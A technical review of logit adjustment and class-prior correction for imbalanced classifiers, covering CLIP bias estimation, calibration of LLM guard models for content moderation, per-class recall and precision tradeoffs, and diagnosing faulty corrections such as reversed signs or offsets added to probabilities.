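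### Estimate an image-text model's hidden prior

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Logit Adjustment*, treat CLIP's bias as the result of a class prior that nobody can count. They take labelled images in which all classes are equally common and look for the shares q_1 to q_K, adding up to 1, that give the fewest errors when the classifier picks the largest

z_k − log q_k.

This amounts to fitting an offset for each class on labelled data and treating the offsets as an estimate of the class mix in pretraining. In a test on a network trained on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance factor of 10, the class shares estimated without the training counts almost exactly matched the true shares.

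With 16 labelled images per class, the correction raised CLIP's average accuracy on 11 datasets from 59.1% to 60.7%. The gain ranged from 0.1 points on pet breeds to 3.2 on scenes. Offsets estimated on one CLIP network also raised the ImageNet accuracy of two larger ones by 0.5 and 0.7 points, so the networks share some of their bias.

On ImageNet, uncorrected CLIP labelled 78.0% of images correctly in the third of classes with the largest estimated shares of the training data, and 57.2% in the third with the smallest. Part of this gap arises because Zhu and colleagues sorted the classes by shares estimated from CLIP's errors, and classes that CLIP predicts too rarely tend to get small estimates.

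The full method combines CLIP with a second model that engineers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on their own labelled data. It adds the two models' logits and subtracts both log priors:

fine-tuned logit + CLIP logit − log π_k − log q_k.

Adding the logits is correct if the two models' outputs are independent within each class, because the evidence from each then multiplies. On ImageNet, the combination raised accuracy from the fine-tuned model's 81.3% to 82.8%. On the third of classes with the smallest estimated shares, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.8%, while WiSE-FT, which averages the two models' weights without removing the bias, lowered it to 76.4%. Tang and colleagues point out that independence fails if the second model learned from CLIP's predictions, since it then repeats some of CLIP's mistakes.

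The estimate applies only to images like those used to make it. Zhu and colleagues imagine pretraining data with equal numbers of dogs and cats, but with more sketches of dogs than of cats. The overall prior is balanced, yet the model may still predict "dog" too often on sketches. Engineers who want to classify sketches therefore need labelled sketches to make the estimate.

### Correct image-text models without labels

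*Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (Seol, Shin and colleagues, 2026) averages CLIP's predictions over unlabelled images, giving confident predictions more weight, and subtracts the logarithm of each class's average from that class's score. Each image's weight is 1 − (entropy / log K), where K is the number of classes and entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread across them. With two classes, an image with probabilities of 50% and 50% has a weight of 0, and one with 90% and 10% has a weight of 0.53.

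On ten datasets, this step raised average accuracy from 64.59% to 68.35%. Adding a correction to the image features raised it to 68.72%. The gain from correction may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Seol and colleagues copied the uncorrected figure from an earlier paper, while their own system averages several captions per class and adds a mirrored copy of each image. About a quarter of the full method's gain came from satellite photographs, where accuracy rose from 50.42% to 61.73%. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, accuracy fell from 93.55% to 92.17%.

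*Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) describes an online version of this correction, which keeps a moving average of the predictions as images arrive. If a class's average rises above 1/K, the correction lowers its score relative to the others.

Corrections like these treat any unevenness in the average predictions as bias, though it may be real. If CLIP labels 70% of a wildlife camera's pictures as dogs and 30% as wolves, either CLIP prefers the word "dog" or there really are more dogs. Both show up as the same offset, but engineers should remove the first and keep the second. Tang and colleagues use the images to tell them apart:

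1. Adjust the class offsets until the average predictions are equal, here 50% and 50%.
2. Group the images by how similar their features are, starting from these balanced predictions, and calculate the new class shares.
3. Keep CLIP's original class mix if the new shares are closer to it than to equal shares. Otherwise, use the balanced predictions.

If the groups come out at 65% dogs and 35% wolves, the images support the imbalance, and the rule keeps the original predictions. If they come out at 53% and 47%, it uses the balanced predictions instead. Because the rule chooses one or the other, it cannot remove only part of the imbalance when both causes are present. Tang and colleagues use the chosen predictions to train another classifier, which beat the other methods trained without labels in all 18 of their settings. That result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the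 rule contributed.

Wrongly assuming that all classes are equally common can lower accuracy. In *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied methods that train parts of CLIP on its own predictions while forcing those predictions to be spread evenly across classes. When the unlabelled images were long-tailed, accuracy fell sharply on the common classes because the methods had relabelled many of their images as rare classes. Training on a model's own predictions can also make an existing bias worse. In *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that classes CLIP already favoured took up a growing share of its predictions over a stream of images. Adjusting only the output scores cannot reinforce the bias in the model's weights, but a poor estimate of the class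 frequencies will still cause wrong predictions.

### Moderation classifiers

A guard model is a language model that labels messages to a chatbot, or the chatbot's replies, as safe or unsafe. Harmful messages are usually the rare class in ordinary use. A bias towards "safe" lets them through, while correcting it too strongly blocks harmless ones.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested output calibration on nine guard models. They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. These are the results for the six models that can judge users' messages, averaged over seven datasets:

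| Guard model | Probability of "safe" for a blank message | Uncorrected gap | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 29.4% | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 53.1% | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
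| WildGuard | 99.5% | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |

Contextual calibration reduced the gap by less than three points for each of five models and increased it by almost ten for WildGuard. A guard model is correct to label a blank message safe, but contextual calibration treats that answer as bias. For WildGuard, it lowers the threshold so far that any message with more than a 0.5% probability of being unsafe gets flagged. The gap fell almost to zero on two datasets that contain only harmful requests, but rose from 33.8 to 58.7 on one that also includes harmless requests. A model that flagged nearly everything would produce this pattern.

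Batch calibration increased the gap for all six models. The increase was largest on datasets far from an even mix of safe and unsafe messages. On the two sets of harmful requests, WildGuard's gap rose from 4.4 to 25.2 and from 6.3 to 30.6, because the method assumes that about half of the messages should be safe. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the class mix caused the increase.

For chatbot replies, temperature scaling reduced the gap for eight of the nine models, while contextual calibration increased it for seven. But temperature scaling doesn't change any labels at the usual threshold, so it cannot help a guard model catch more harmful replies. Liu and colleagues did not report how any of the corrections changed recall for harmful content.

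Some guard models miss a large share of harmful content. On the moderation benchmark *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Both raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, so they might do better with a lower threshold for labeling an item "unsafe".

Studies that vary the threshold show how many more safe items a model flags when it catches more harmful ones. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) sets each model's threshold to limit the share of safe items it flags. At a limit of 5%, the guard model of the same name caught 78.6% of harmful requests, and at 10% it caught 88.6%. If those rates held in a service where 1% of requests are harmful, then out of 10,000 requests the model would catch about 79 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 495 harmless ones at the 5% limit. Raising the limit to 10% would let it catch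 ten more harmful requests but flag another 495 harmless ones.

*Bielik Guard* (2026) makes the opposite change to a pair of Polish safety classifiers, to reduce false alarms about crime. On 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, recall fell by 4 to 15 points and precision rose by about one point. The new versions flagged only 0.63% to 0.73% of real users' harmless prompts.

Moving a threshold works only if the scores vary enough. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that outputs only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning model put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. When it could flag no more than 1% of safe items, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, because almost no scores lay between 0 and 1. An offset has the same problem, so engineers should check how much a guard model's scores vary before trying to correct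 them.

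## Check which classes gained and which lost

Output correction usually narrows the gap in recall between rare and frequent classes but seldom closes it. Some classes lose correct predictions while others gain them, and too strong a correction can leave frequent classes with lower recall than rare ones. On data with natural class frequencies, the correction also lowers precision for rare classes. Averages hide much of this, so engineers should compare each class's recall and precision before and after the correction.

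### What the frequent classes pay

Wang and colleagues classify the 20% of classes with the most training examples as frequent and the other 80% as rare. The table gives the accuracy for each group before and after logit adjustment, counting only inputs whose true class was among the ten the model scored highest. A negative gap means that accuracy is higher for the rare classes.

| Dataset | Rare classes | Frequent classes | Gap before | Gap after |
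|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 47.4% → 59.5% | 76.7% → 68.1% | 29.3 points | 8.6 points |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 37.5% → 41.7% | 60.0% → 58.9% | 22.5 points | 17.2 points |
| GMDB | 62.9% → 78.8% | 64.7% → 65.1% | 1.8 points | −13.7 points |
| Places-LT | 46.3% → 47.9% | 37.9% → 30.4% | −8.4 points | −17.5 points |

On ImageNet-LT, the correction closed 71% of the gap. Rare classes gained 12.1 points and frequent classes lost 8.6. On iNaturalist, it closed only 24%. Rare classes gained 4.2 points and frequent classes lost 1.1. Overall accuracy rose on both because most of the counted images belong to rare classes. For each correct answer lost on frequent classes, the model gained between four and five on rare ones.

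Nearly 400 ImageNet-LT classes have more than 100 training images each, but only 200 classes count as frequent, so almost half of these well-supplied classes are in the rare group. After correction, accuracy on the rare classes fell from 68.4% with a shortlist of five to 59.5% with ten and 48.4% with fifty, because a longer shortlist includes harder images. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing a model before and after correction, but they overstate its recall.

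Recall over all test images shows a similar pattern. The effective-prior correction by Bhat and colleagues roughly halved the recall gap between many-shot and few-shot classes on ImageNet-LT and reversed it on iNaturalist.

On Places-LT, logit adjustment overcorrected because Wang and colleagues had already trained the network's final layer with class-balanced weights. The network was more accurate on rare classes than on frequent ones before any adjustment. Logit adjustment then lowered accuracy on frequent classes by 7.5 points and raised it on rare classes by 1.6. Dividing by the weight norms reduced accuracy on frequent classes from 37.9% to zero. Offsets learned from labelled images barely changed accuracy, leaving it at 46.9% for rare classes and 37.4% for frequent ones.

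The result on GMDB, a set of facial photographs of people with rare diseases, is harder to judge. The accuracy gap grew to almost 14 points in favour of rare diseases, but neither group lost accuracy. The correction would be rejected if evenness were the only criterion, but it doesn't seem to make any patients worse off.

More elaborate corrections involve the same tradeoff between rare and frequent classes. REPAIR adapts the correction to the other classes on the shortlist. On ImageNet-LT, it scored 1.3 points higher than logit adjustment on rare classes but 2.4 points lower on frequent ones.

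### Look below the group averages

A group's average recall can rise while recall falls for many of its classes. With the training set of 9,000 dogs, 900 foxes and 100 wolves, full logit adjustment raises the fox score by 2.3 relative to dog and lowers it by 2.2 relative to wolf. Some fox pictures that were misclassified as dogs are then classified correctly, but others are newly misclassified as wolves. Fox recall may therefore rise or fall, depending on which animal foxes resemble more. Among head classes, one that looks like no rare class loses almost no recall, while a rare class's closest lookalike may account for most of the loss.

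*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) gives a class-by-class count, which most work on logit adjustment lacks, but it does so for a different correction. The paper deals with conformal prediction, in which a model returns a set of possible classes instead of one answer. A class's coverage is the share of its examples for which that set includes the true class. The method adjusts the threshold for entering the set separately for each class, including classes with no labelled examples to fit on.

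On 300 such ImageNet classes, the lowest coverage rose from 65.8% to 69.1%, but coverage improved for only 11.3% of the classes and worsened for 43.3%, and the average fell by 0.4 points. A different class had the lowest coverage after the correction. Each class had about 76 test images, so a single image changes its coverage by 1.3 points, and many of these changes may be that small. These percentages don't measure the effect of logit adjustment, but worst-class recall is also a minimum, so it too can rise while more classes lose than gain.

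To get such a count for their own model, engineers can save its prediction for every test image before and after the correction. For each class, they count the images that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and note which classes the model assigned the newly wrong images to. If 6 of a class's 50 test images became right and 4 became wrong, its recall rose by 4 points, although 10 predictions changed. If all 4 newly wrong images were assigned to the same rare class, the engineers know which two classes to examine. If they were spread over many classes, a smaller τ is the more obvious thing to try.

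### Why more recall costs precision

Adding a fixed amount to a class's score moves the boundary between classes but, as Zhu and colleagues note in their work on Balanced Softmax, doesn't change the network's features. Suppose a model sorts pictures into dogs and wolves, and we rank the pictures by how far the wolf logit exceeds the dog logit. The model labels every picture above a cutoff "wolf". Adding 4.6 to the wolf logit lowers the cutoff but keeps the pictures in the same order. If a dog picture ranks above a wolf picture, any shift that gets the wolf right will also label the dog a wolf.

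As the shift grows, the model may find more wolves and mislabel more dogs, but neither number can fall. Likewise, with many classes, raising only one class's score cannot lower that class's recall or raise any other class's recall.

When a class is rare, even a small rise in its false-alarm rate can add far more false alarms than correct answers. For example, if 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to a rare class, a correction that raises its recall from 40% to 70% and its false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 3% adds 30 correct answers and about 287 false alarms.

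| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rare examples found | 40 | 70 |
| False alarms | 10 | 297 |
| Precision | 80% | 19% |
| F1 for the rare class | 53% | 30% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70.0% | 83.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.3% | 96.7% |

Balanced accuracy rises by more than 13 points, while four out of five alarms are now false. The general formula for a class with share π, recall r and false-alarm rate f is

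precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

On a balanced test set, π would be 0.5, and the same two models would have precisions of 99.8% and 95.9%. Long-tailed benchmarks mostly use balanced sets of test images, so a correction can seem to do little harm on them and still overwhelm users with false alarms.

The correction in the example finds 30 more rare inputs but adds 287 false alarms, or 9.6 for each additional rare input found. This is worthwhile only if missing a rare input is more than 9.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. The ratio is worse for inputs that barely pass the threshold. Full logit adjustment sets the threshold for a class this rare at a probability of 1%, so if the probabilities are accurate, only about one in 100 of the inputs just above it belongs to the class. Lowering τ removes the flags from these inputs first.

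### The single-cell benchmark

Dong and Zhong (2026) found a similar trade-off in biology in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. They took three networks pretrained on the gene activity of individual cells and trained them further to identify each cell's type. They compared six training losses on three datasets, running each combination of network, loss and dataset three times, for 162 runs in all. They counted a cell type as rare if it made up less than 5% of the training cells.

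One of the six losses was the training-time version of logit adjustment, which puts the offset inside the loss. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, it raised average recall on rare types from 63.9% to 69.4%, but lowered average macro F1 from 72.0% to 70.5%. Its precision on rare types was the lowest of the six, 10.6 points below the highest.

Retraining with class-balanced loss, which gives examples of rare classes more weight, reached almost the same recall, 69.3%. It also raised precision on rare types by 3.1 points and macro F1 to 74.7%. Retraining can improve recall and precision together because it can change the features as well as the decision boundary.

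Dong and Zhong did not test logit adjustment after training, so their figures can't be applied to it directly. They attribute the extra recall mainly to a shifted threshold. Their results for the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks cells across all thresholds, fit that explanation. For rare types, the area was 70.0% with the logit-adjusted loss and 71.2% with cross-entropy, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. If the explanation is right, correcting a finished model should also lower precision, because it only shifts the threshold. They used default settings throughout, so a weaker correction might have lowered precision less.

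In the multiple sclerosis dataset, phagocytes and oligodendrocyte C cells had only three training examples each, and their F1 stayed near zero with every loss. When trained with cross-entropy, all three networks assigned 91% to 97% of the phagocytes they misclassified to the same two other types. Raising the phagocyte score enough to recover those cells would probably also cause many cells of those two types to be mislabeled as phagocytes.

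Dong and Zhong then fitted a new linear classifier to the networks' features and got an F1 of 17.5% to 46.5% for the two types. They conclude that the features contain a signal that the losses fail to use. But they fitted it on four-fifths of the test cells at a time, so it learned from roughly 27 examples of one type and 66 of the other, whereas the networks had three. The result is therefore stronger evidence that labelling more cells would help than that the losses are at fault.

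They also report that, among 19 other rare types, those with the fewest training cells gained the most F1 from a change of loss. They measured each type's gain with whichever of six losses suited it best, which inflates the gains of types with noisy scores. Those tend to be the smallest types, so the real relationship may be weaker than the reported correlation of −0.77.

### Unequal accuracy on balanced data

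A class can do badly for reasons other than rarity. In *Hessian Surgery*, Vigna and Bontemps (2026) trained a 50-layer network on the original CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in every class. The network classified only 68.6% of cats correctly, compared with 93.1% of ships.

Logit adjustment did not change the classifier's predictions, because every class has a prior of 0.1 and therefore gets the same offset. Dividing each class's score by the square of its weight norm raised recall for cats to 74.8% but lowered it for dogs from 69.0% to 66.3%.

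Vigna and Bontemps list results for every class before and after applying their method, which goes further than output correction because it changes the network's weights. They shift the weights along nine directions in which the training loss has the sharpest curvature, and choose the size of each shift by measuring how it affects each class's accuracy.

| Class | Change in points | Recall before | Recall after |
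|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +7.5 | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| Dog | +5.9 | 69.0% | 74.9% |
| Car | +1.7 | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| Bird | +1.5 | 81.7% | 83.2% |
| Truck | −1.1 | 89.5% | 88.4% |
| Frog | −1.4 | 90.6% | 89.2% |
| Ship | −3.1 | 93.1% | 90.0% |
| Plane | −3.3 | 89.2% | 85.9% |
| Deer | −3.5 | 85.2% | 81.7% |
| Horse | −6.5 | 90.5% | 84.0% |

Six of the ten classes lost recall, even though the standard deviation of recall across classes fell from 8.6 points to 5.5 and overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.7%. The method limits how much a class with recall above 85% is expected to lose in each step, but horses still lost 6.5 points over eight steps. With about 500 test images per class, changes of a point or two mean little.

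The spread is wider on ImageNet, whose classes are also close to equal in size. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Classes Are Not Equal*, found that a 50-layer network recognised every test picture of an ostrich but only 16% of those labelled "screen". They sorted the classes by this network's recall and split them into thirds, which averaged 93.1%, 81.1% and 59.4%. Sorting by a model's own results exaggerates the gap, because some classes land in the bottom third by chance. But a more accurate network, a vision transformer, scored 95.4% and 68.9% on the same top and bottom thirds, so most of the gap is real.

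Cui and colleagues trace the problem to the features. The weight norms in the final layer were already about equal, so τ-norm had little to correct. The model also mislabeled more examples from other classes as hard classes than as easy ones. In long-tailed data, the model usually predicts a tail class too rarely, so raising that class's score makes sense, but raising the score of "screen" could add to its many false positives.

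Hard classes also seem to be more varied. Cui and colleagues and *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) both report that the features of hard classes scatter more widely and overlap with those of other classes. The second paper bases its training loss on how widely each class scatters, because a loss based on class frequency becomes ordinary cross-entropy when all classes are equally common.

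Offsets learned from labelled examples need not be equal on balanced data, so they could still shift some answers from dog to cat. But where the two classes overlap, raising recall for cats lowers it for dogs. Comparing a class with others of the same size can help show whether its size explains its low recall. If the others have higher recall, a correction based on frequency will fix at most part of the problem.

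### Confidence after the correction

A correction changes the model's probabilities as well as its answers, and the new probabilities suit only one mix of classes. The blurred picture of a grey animal shows how far off they can be for a different mix. A wolf is 20 times as likely as a dog to produce that picture, but the training data had a hundred dogs for every wolf.

| Model | Answer and confidence | Right on balanced data | Right on natural data |
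|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Dog, 83% | 5% of the time | 83% of the time |
| Full logit adjustment | Wolf, 95% | 95% of the time | 17% of the time |

Each model is perfectly calibrated on one kind of data and badly overconfident on the other. Engineers who report a calibration error should therefore say which class mix they measured it on.

In *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022) point out that logit adjustment gives correct probabilities for balanced data only if the original probabilities were correct for the training mix. Calibration on that mix is necessary but not sufficient, since a model that always outputs the class frequencies is calibrated but useless. They found that networks trained with Balanced Softmax, which includes the offset in its loss, were still poorly calibrated. To fix this, they train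 on blends of two images with blended labels, called mixup. Mixup leaves the class prior unchanged, so the offset stays correct, but it can't help with a network that is already trained.

For a finished network, the usual remedy is temperature scaling, and Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, measured how far it goes without any correction for the prior. They trained networks on CIFAR-10-LT, fitted the temperature on held-out images with the same skew, and tested on balanced images. The figures are average gaps between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

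| Imbalance factor | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Chen and Su's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.8 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 17.4 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Chen and Su's method also fits a single temperature, but it gives some tail-class examples more weight, using similar head classes to estimate what a fuller sample of each tail class would look like. This helps, but a large error remains at an imbalance factor of 100. They assume that a given picture has the same class probabilities in the skewed and balanced data, but under label shift those probabilities change. None of the methods they compared subtracts the class prior, so logit adjustment might remove some of the remaining error.

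The two corrections work together if engineers divide the logits by the temperature first and then subtract the log priors. The order can change the probabilities even when it doesn't change the predicted class. If a network's logits are twice as far apart as they should be, subtracting twice the log priors (τ = 2) picks the right class but leaves the gaps between the corrected scores twice as large as they should be. Odds of 20 to 1 then become 400 to 1, which raises the confidence from 95% to 99.8%. Dividing the corrected scores by 2 fixes this. Engineers who chose τ by searching for the best balanced accuracy should fit a temperature to the corrected scores before reporting the probabilities.

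On data with natural class frequencies, the corrected probabilities are too high for rare classes, however well the engineers fit the temperature. Medical researchers have seen the same problem in models trained on artificially balanced data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on the resampling method SMOTE, says calibration is the area with the strongest independent evidence. In one study it covers, resampling made logistic regression strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome, and moving the threshold improved the balance between the two kinds of error at least as much. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) retested published clinical prediction tasks and found that resampling barely changed how well the models ranked patients but often made the predicted risks less accurate.

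Output correction causes the same exaggeration, but it is easy to undo, because adding the log priors back to the scores restores the original probabilities exactly. The effects of resampling can't always be reversed this way. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that a formula based on the class prior corrects models trained with some common-class examples removed, but fails after SMOTE, whose synthetic examples also change what the rare class looks like.

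Engineers can therefore keep both sets of scores. They can use the corrected scores to choose a class and the original scores, after temperature scaling, to report how likely that class is. A wildlife camera could send the ranger a wolf alert for the blurred animal while reporting a 17% chance that it is a wolf.

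## Diagnose a correction that goes wrong

A correction can lower recall for the rare classes it should help, cut recall for the common classes to almost zero, or have almost no effect. Engineers can trace most of these failures using saved logits and labels. Arithmetic errors are worth checking for first, because the check takes minutes and they can easily be mistaken for a property of the data.

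### Wrong sign or wrong kind of score

The sign is easy to get wrong because the logarithm of a class share is negative. Subtracting it from the scores after training raises rare classes, but inside the training loss it is added. With class shares of 0.90 for dogs and 0.01 for wolves, the correct full-strength offsets after training are +0.11 and +4.61. With the sign reversed, they are −0.11 and −4.61, and the model finds even fewer wolves than it did without the correction. A search over τ values from 0 upward will then usually pick 0.

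Counting the predictions for each class as τ rises is a reliable test. Raising τ increases the rarest class's score relative to every other class, so the number of inputs the model assigns to it can never fall. The most common class's score drops relative to the others, so its count can never rise. If either count moves in the wrong direction, the offsets have the wrong sign or are in a different class order from the logits.

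*MONICA* (2024), a benchmark of more than 30 long-tail methods on medical images, includes a result that looks like a reversed sign. These are recalls on ISIC-2019-LT, a set of skin images in eight classes, at an imbalance factor of 100:

| Method, as named in the benchmark | Head | Medium | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 79.0% | 60.7% | 38.3% |
| Logits Adjust Loss | 80.5% | 50.7% | 26.3% |
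| PriorCELoss | 65.0% | 57.0% | 56.0% |
| Logits Adjust Posthoc | 75.0% | 59.3% | 49.3% |

"Logits Adjust Loss" and "PriorCELoss" should both include the log-prior offset in the training loss, yet they move tail recall in opposite directions. At an imbalance factor of 500, tail recall was 12.7% with ordinary training, 2.7% with Logits Adjust Loss and 43.3% with PriorCELoss. The benchmark's formula for PriorCELoss has the correct plus sign. A minus sign in Logits Adjust Loss would make the network learn the prior twice, which would produce this pattern. The reversed sign is inferred from these results, and only the code could confirm it.

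Adding the offset to probabilities instead of logits does more damage. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, but the full-strength offsets for dog and wolf differ by 4.5. The model would answer "wolf" for every picture, however clearly it showed a dog. Even at τ = 0.25 the offsets differ by 1.1, so "dog" could never score higher than "wolf".

If accuracy on the common classes collapses at a small τ, engineers may have added the offsets to probabilities instead of logits. They can check whether the numbers in each output vector are all between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If so, they need to take logarithms before adding the offsets.

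### The collapse on ISIC-2019

Vigna and Bontemps tried both logit adjustment and τ-norm, which divides each logit by a power of its class's weight norm, on the full ISIC-2019 dataset. It has 25,331 skin images in eight diagnostic classes, about half of them nevi, or ordinary moles. They had trained a 50-layer network with cross-entropy, and they measured recall on 1,900 other images:

| Class | Uncorrected | Logit adjustment, τ = 0.25 | τ-norm, γ = 0.25 |
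|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 85.9% | 1.7% | 86.0% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 74.4% | 40.4% | 74.4% |
| Melanoma | 47.2% | 23.0% | 46.9% |
| Benign keratosis | 36.5% | 12.7% | 35.5% |
| Dermatofibroma | 33.3% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 31.9% | 34.0% | 31.9% |
| Actinic keratosis | 26.2% | 32.3% | 24.6% |
| Vascular lesion | 10.5% | 57.9% | 10.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 43.2% | 35.7% | 42.9% |
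| Overall accuracy | 67.7% | 14.9% | 67.6% |

Vigna and Bontemps checked the sign in their code, and the results are consistent with it being correct, since the two rarest classes gained the most. They argue that the network underestimates rare classes by far more than the class shares imply, so the correction fails to remove the bias in proportion and overshoots once τ is large enough for a rare class to pass the most common one.

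The arithmetic doesn't support this. Nevi make up 50.8% of the images and vascular lesions 0.9%, so the logarithm of their ratio is about 4.0. At τ = 0.25, logit adjustment raises the vascular logit by only about 1.0 relative to the nevus logit. (The paper gives the share of nevi as 67% in one place, which would make the shift 1.1.) If the network had scored vascular lesions too low by more than 4.0, a shift of 1.0 would still leave them too low by more than 3.0, and most nevi should have kept their label.

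A shift of 1.0 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. It can change a nevus prediction only if some other class already has at least 36% of the nevus probability, so the nevus probability can be at most 73%. Recall for nevi fell by 84 points, so at least 84% of all the nevi in the test would need to meet this condition. A network that classifies most nevi correctly could give them such low probabilities, but this would be unusual, given that Guo and colleagues found modern networks to be overconfident.

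One possible cause is that the code added the offsets to probabilities. The paper describes training with "softmax outputs", which suggests that the network's final layer may have returned probabilities, but it doesn't link to any code that could confirm this.

The inference fits the numbers well. The offsets for nevi and the rarest classes would differ by about 1.0, which is the largest possible difference between two probabilities. A nevus would therefore be classified as one only if the network were almost certain, and recall for nevi would fall close to zero. Dermatofibroma has slightly fewer training images than vascular lesion (203 against 215), so it would have the largest offset and become the default answer, and it did have the highest recall.

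Vigna and Bontemps's run on CIFAR-10 could not have exposed the fault, because the dataset is balanced. Every class gets the same offset, so the predictions stay the same whether the offsets are added to logits or probabilities. The check requires a skewed dataset, on which engineers can correct the logits, separately multiply the softmax probabilities by π_k^(−τ), and confirm that both methods predict the same class for every image.

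The results in *MONICA* make it unlikely that skin images themselves cause the collapse. That benchmark also used a 50-layer network on subsets of the same collection. Adjusting the logits after training raised tail recall by 11 points at an imbalance factor of 100, by 21 at 200 and by 20 at 500. Head recall fell by only 4, 2 and 6 points, respectively.

The τ-norm result can be explained without a mistake. The weight norms in Vigna and Bontemps's network ranged only from 1.40 to 1.60, so an exponent of 0.25 changes the size of one logit relative to another by at most 3.4%. The bias could be in the directions of the weights or in the constants of the final layer, so nearly equal norms don't establish Vigna and Bontemps's conclusion that the imbalance lies in the features.

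In the *MONICA* tests, τ-norm lowered tail recall from 38.3% to 34.0% at a factor of 100 and from 12.7% to 3.7% at 500. This may be because the benchmark trained its networks with Adam, which can leave rare classes with larger norms than common ones.

### Correcting a model that is already balanced

A sign of double correction is that rare classes do as well as frequent ones, or better, before engineers adjust any scores. This happened on Places-LT, where Wang and colleagues had trained the final layer with class-balanced weights. Rare classes were already ahead, and logit adjustment then doubled their lead. Class-balanced weights already build the full correction into the scores, so adjusting the logits at strength τ gives a total strength of about 1 + τ.

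The mistake lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 44.7% to 44.5%, on the roughly 5,600 test images whose true class was on the model's ten-class shortlist. The change was small because the model lost about 80 correct answers on frequent classes but gained about 70 on rare ones.

The paper's appendix lists a τ of 0 for Places-LT, but logit adjustment with a strength of 0 cannot change any answer. It also lists 0 for GMDB, the set of facial photographs, where logit adjustment raised accuracy by 6.6 points. The listed values therefore probably belong to REPAIR, the method Wang and colleagues proposed, rather than to the logit adjustment they compared it with.

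On Places-LT, τ-norm reduced recall to zero for frequent classes and from 46.3% to 24.5% for rare ones, so it did more harm than shifting answers from frequent classes to rare ones. When both groups lose this much, the rescaled scores have probably pushed many images into a few unrelated classes, and counting predictions per class would show which ones. Measuring only repaired errors would have hidden the damage, because among images the original model got wrong, τ-norm moved the true class above the strongest wrong one 40.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for logit adjustment.

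GMDB may be a milder case of double correction, because Wang and colleagues had already divided its logits by the square root of the weight norms before they compared any methods. That may be why accuracy on rare diseases was almost equal to accuracy on frequent ones before logit adjustment and much higher afterward. Neither group lost accuracy, though, so a second correction isn't always harmful.

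Engineers can check the training recipe for an earlier correction, such as class weights, balanced sampling, a prior-aware loss or normalised weights. If there is no recipe, they can average the model's probabilities over balanced held-out images. Averages that do not fall from common to rare classes suggest that little frequency bias remains. Low recall for common classes is weaker evidence, because those classes may be harder. Engineers can also include negative values in the search for τ. A best value near 0 means there is no bias left to remove, and a clearly negative one means training overcorrected.

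The remedy is to leave the scores unchanged, or to use the effective prior to correct only the remaining bias. The effective prior also helps when the class counts are misleading. In semi-supervised learning, a model labels part of its own training data. *CoLA* argues that simple counting overestimates how common head classes are in this setting. Subtracting priors based on such counts would overcorrect.

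### Tuning on images the network has memorised

Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 99.99% on its training images. For a picture of a dog, the dog logit is about 9.2 above the wolf logit. With 100 dogs for every wolf in the training data, full logit adjustment (τ = 1) reduces that gap by 4.6, so no training image's predicted label changes at any τ up to about 2. Accuracy on these images is therefore nearly perfect at every τ in that range, and tuning τ on them gives an arbitrary value.

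If accuracy stays close to 100% as τ changes, the search for τ was probably run on images the network has memorised. The choice of τ matters on new images, which are less clear-cut. Engineers can check by repeating the search on held-out images and comparing average confidence with accuracy there. If confidence is much higher than accuracy, they should fit a temperature on the held-out images before subtracting the log priors. Class offsets learned from memorised images have the same weakness, because the network makes almost no errors on those images to learn from.

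### Too few tail examples, or a τ chosen on the test set

Part of a correction's gain can come from fitting chance patterns in the images used for tuning. When Vigna and Bontemps shifted a network's weights on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of class recall fell by 6.2% on the images they used to choose the shifts, but by only 1.6% on held-out images. They attribute part of the difference to overfitting.

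Choosing τ on the test set carries the same risk, though a smaller one, because τ is a single number. If this is the problem, the gain shrinks on new data. Engineers who suspect it can choose τ on one half of the test images, measure the gain on the other half, then swap the halves. If the gain mostly disappears, they need a separate calibration set and a new test.

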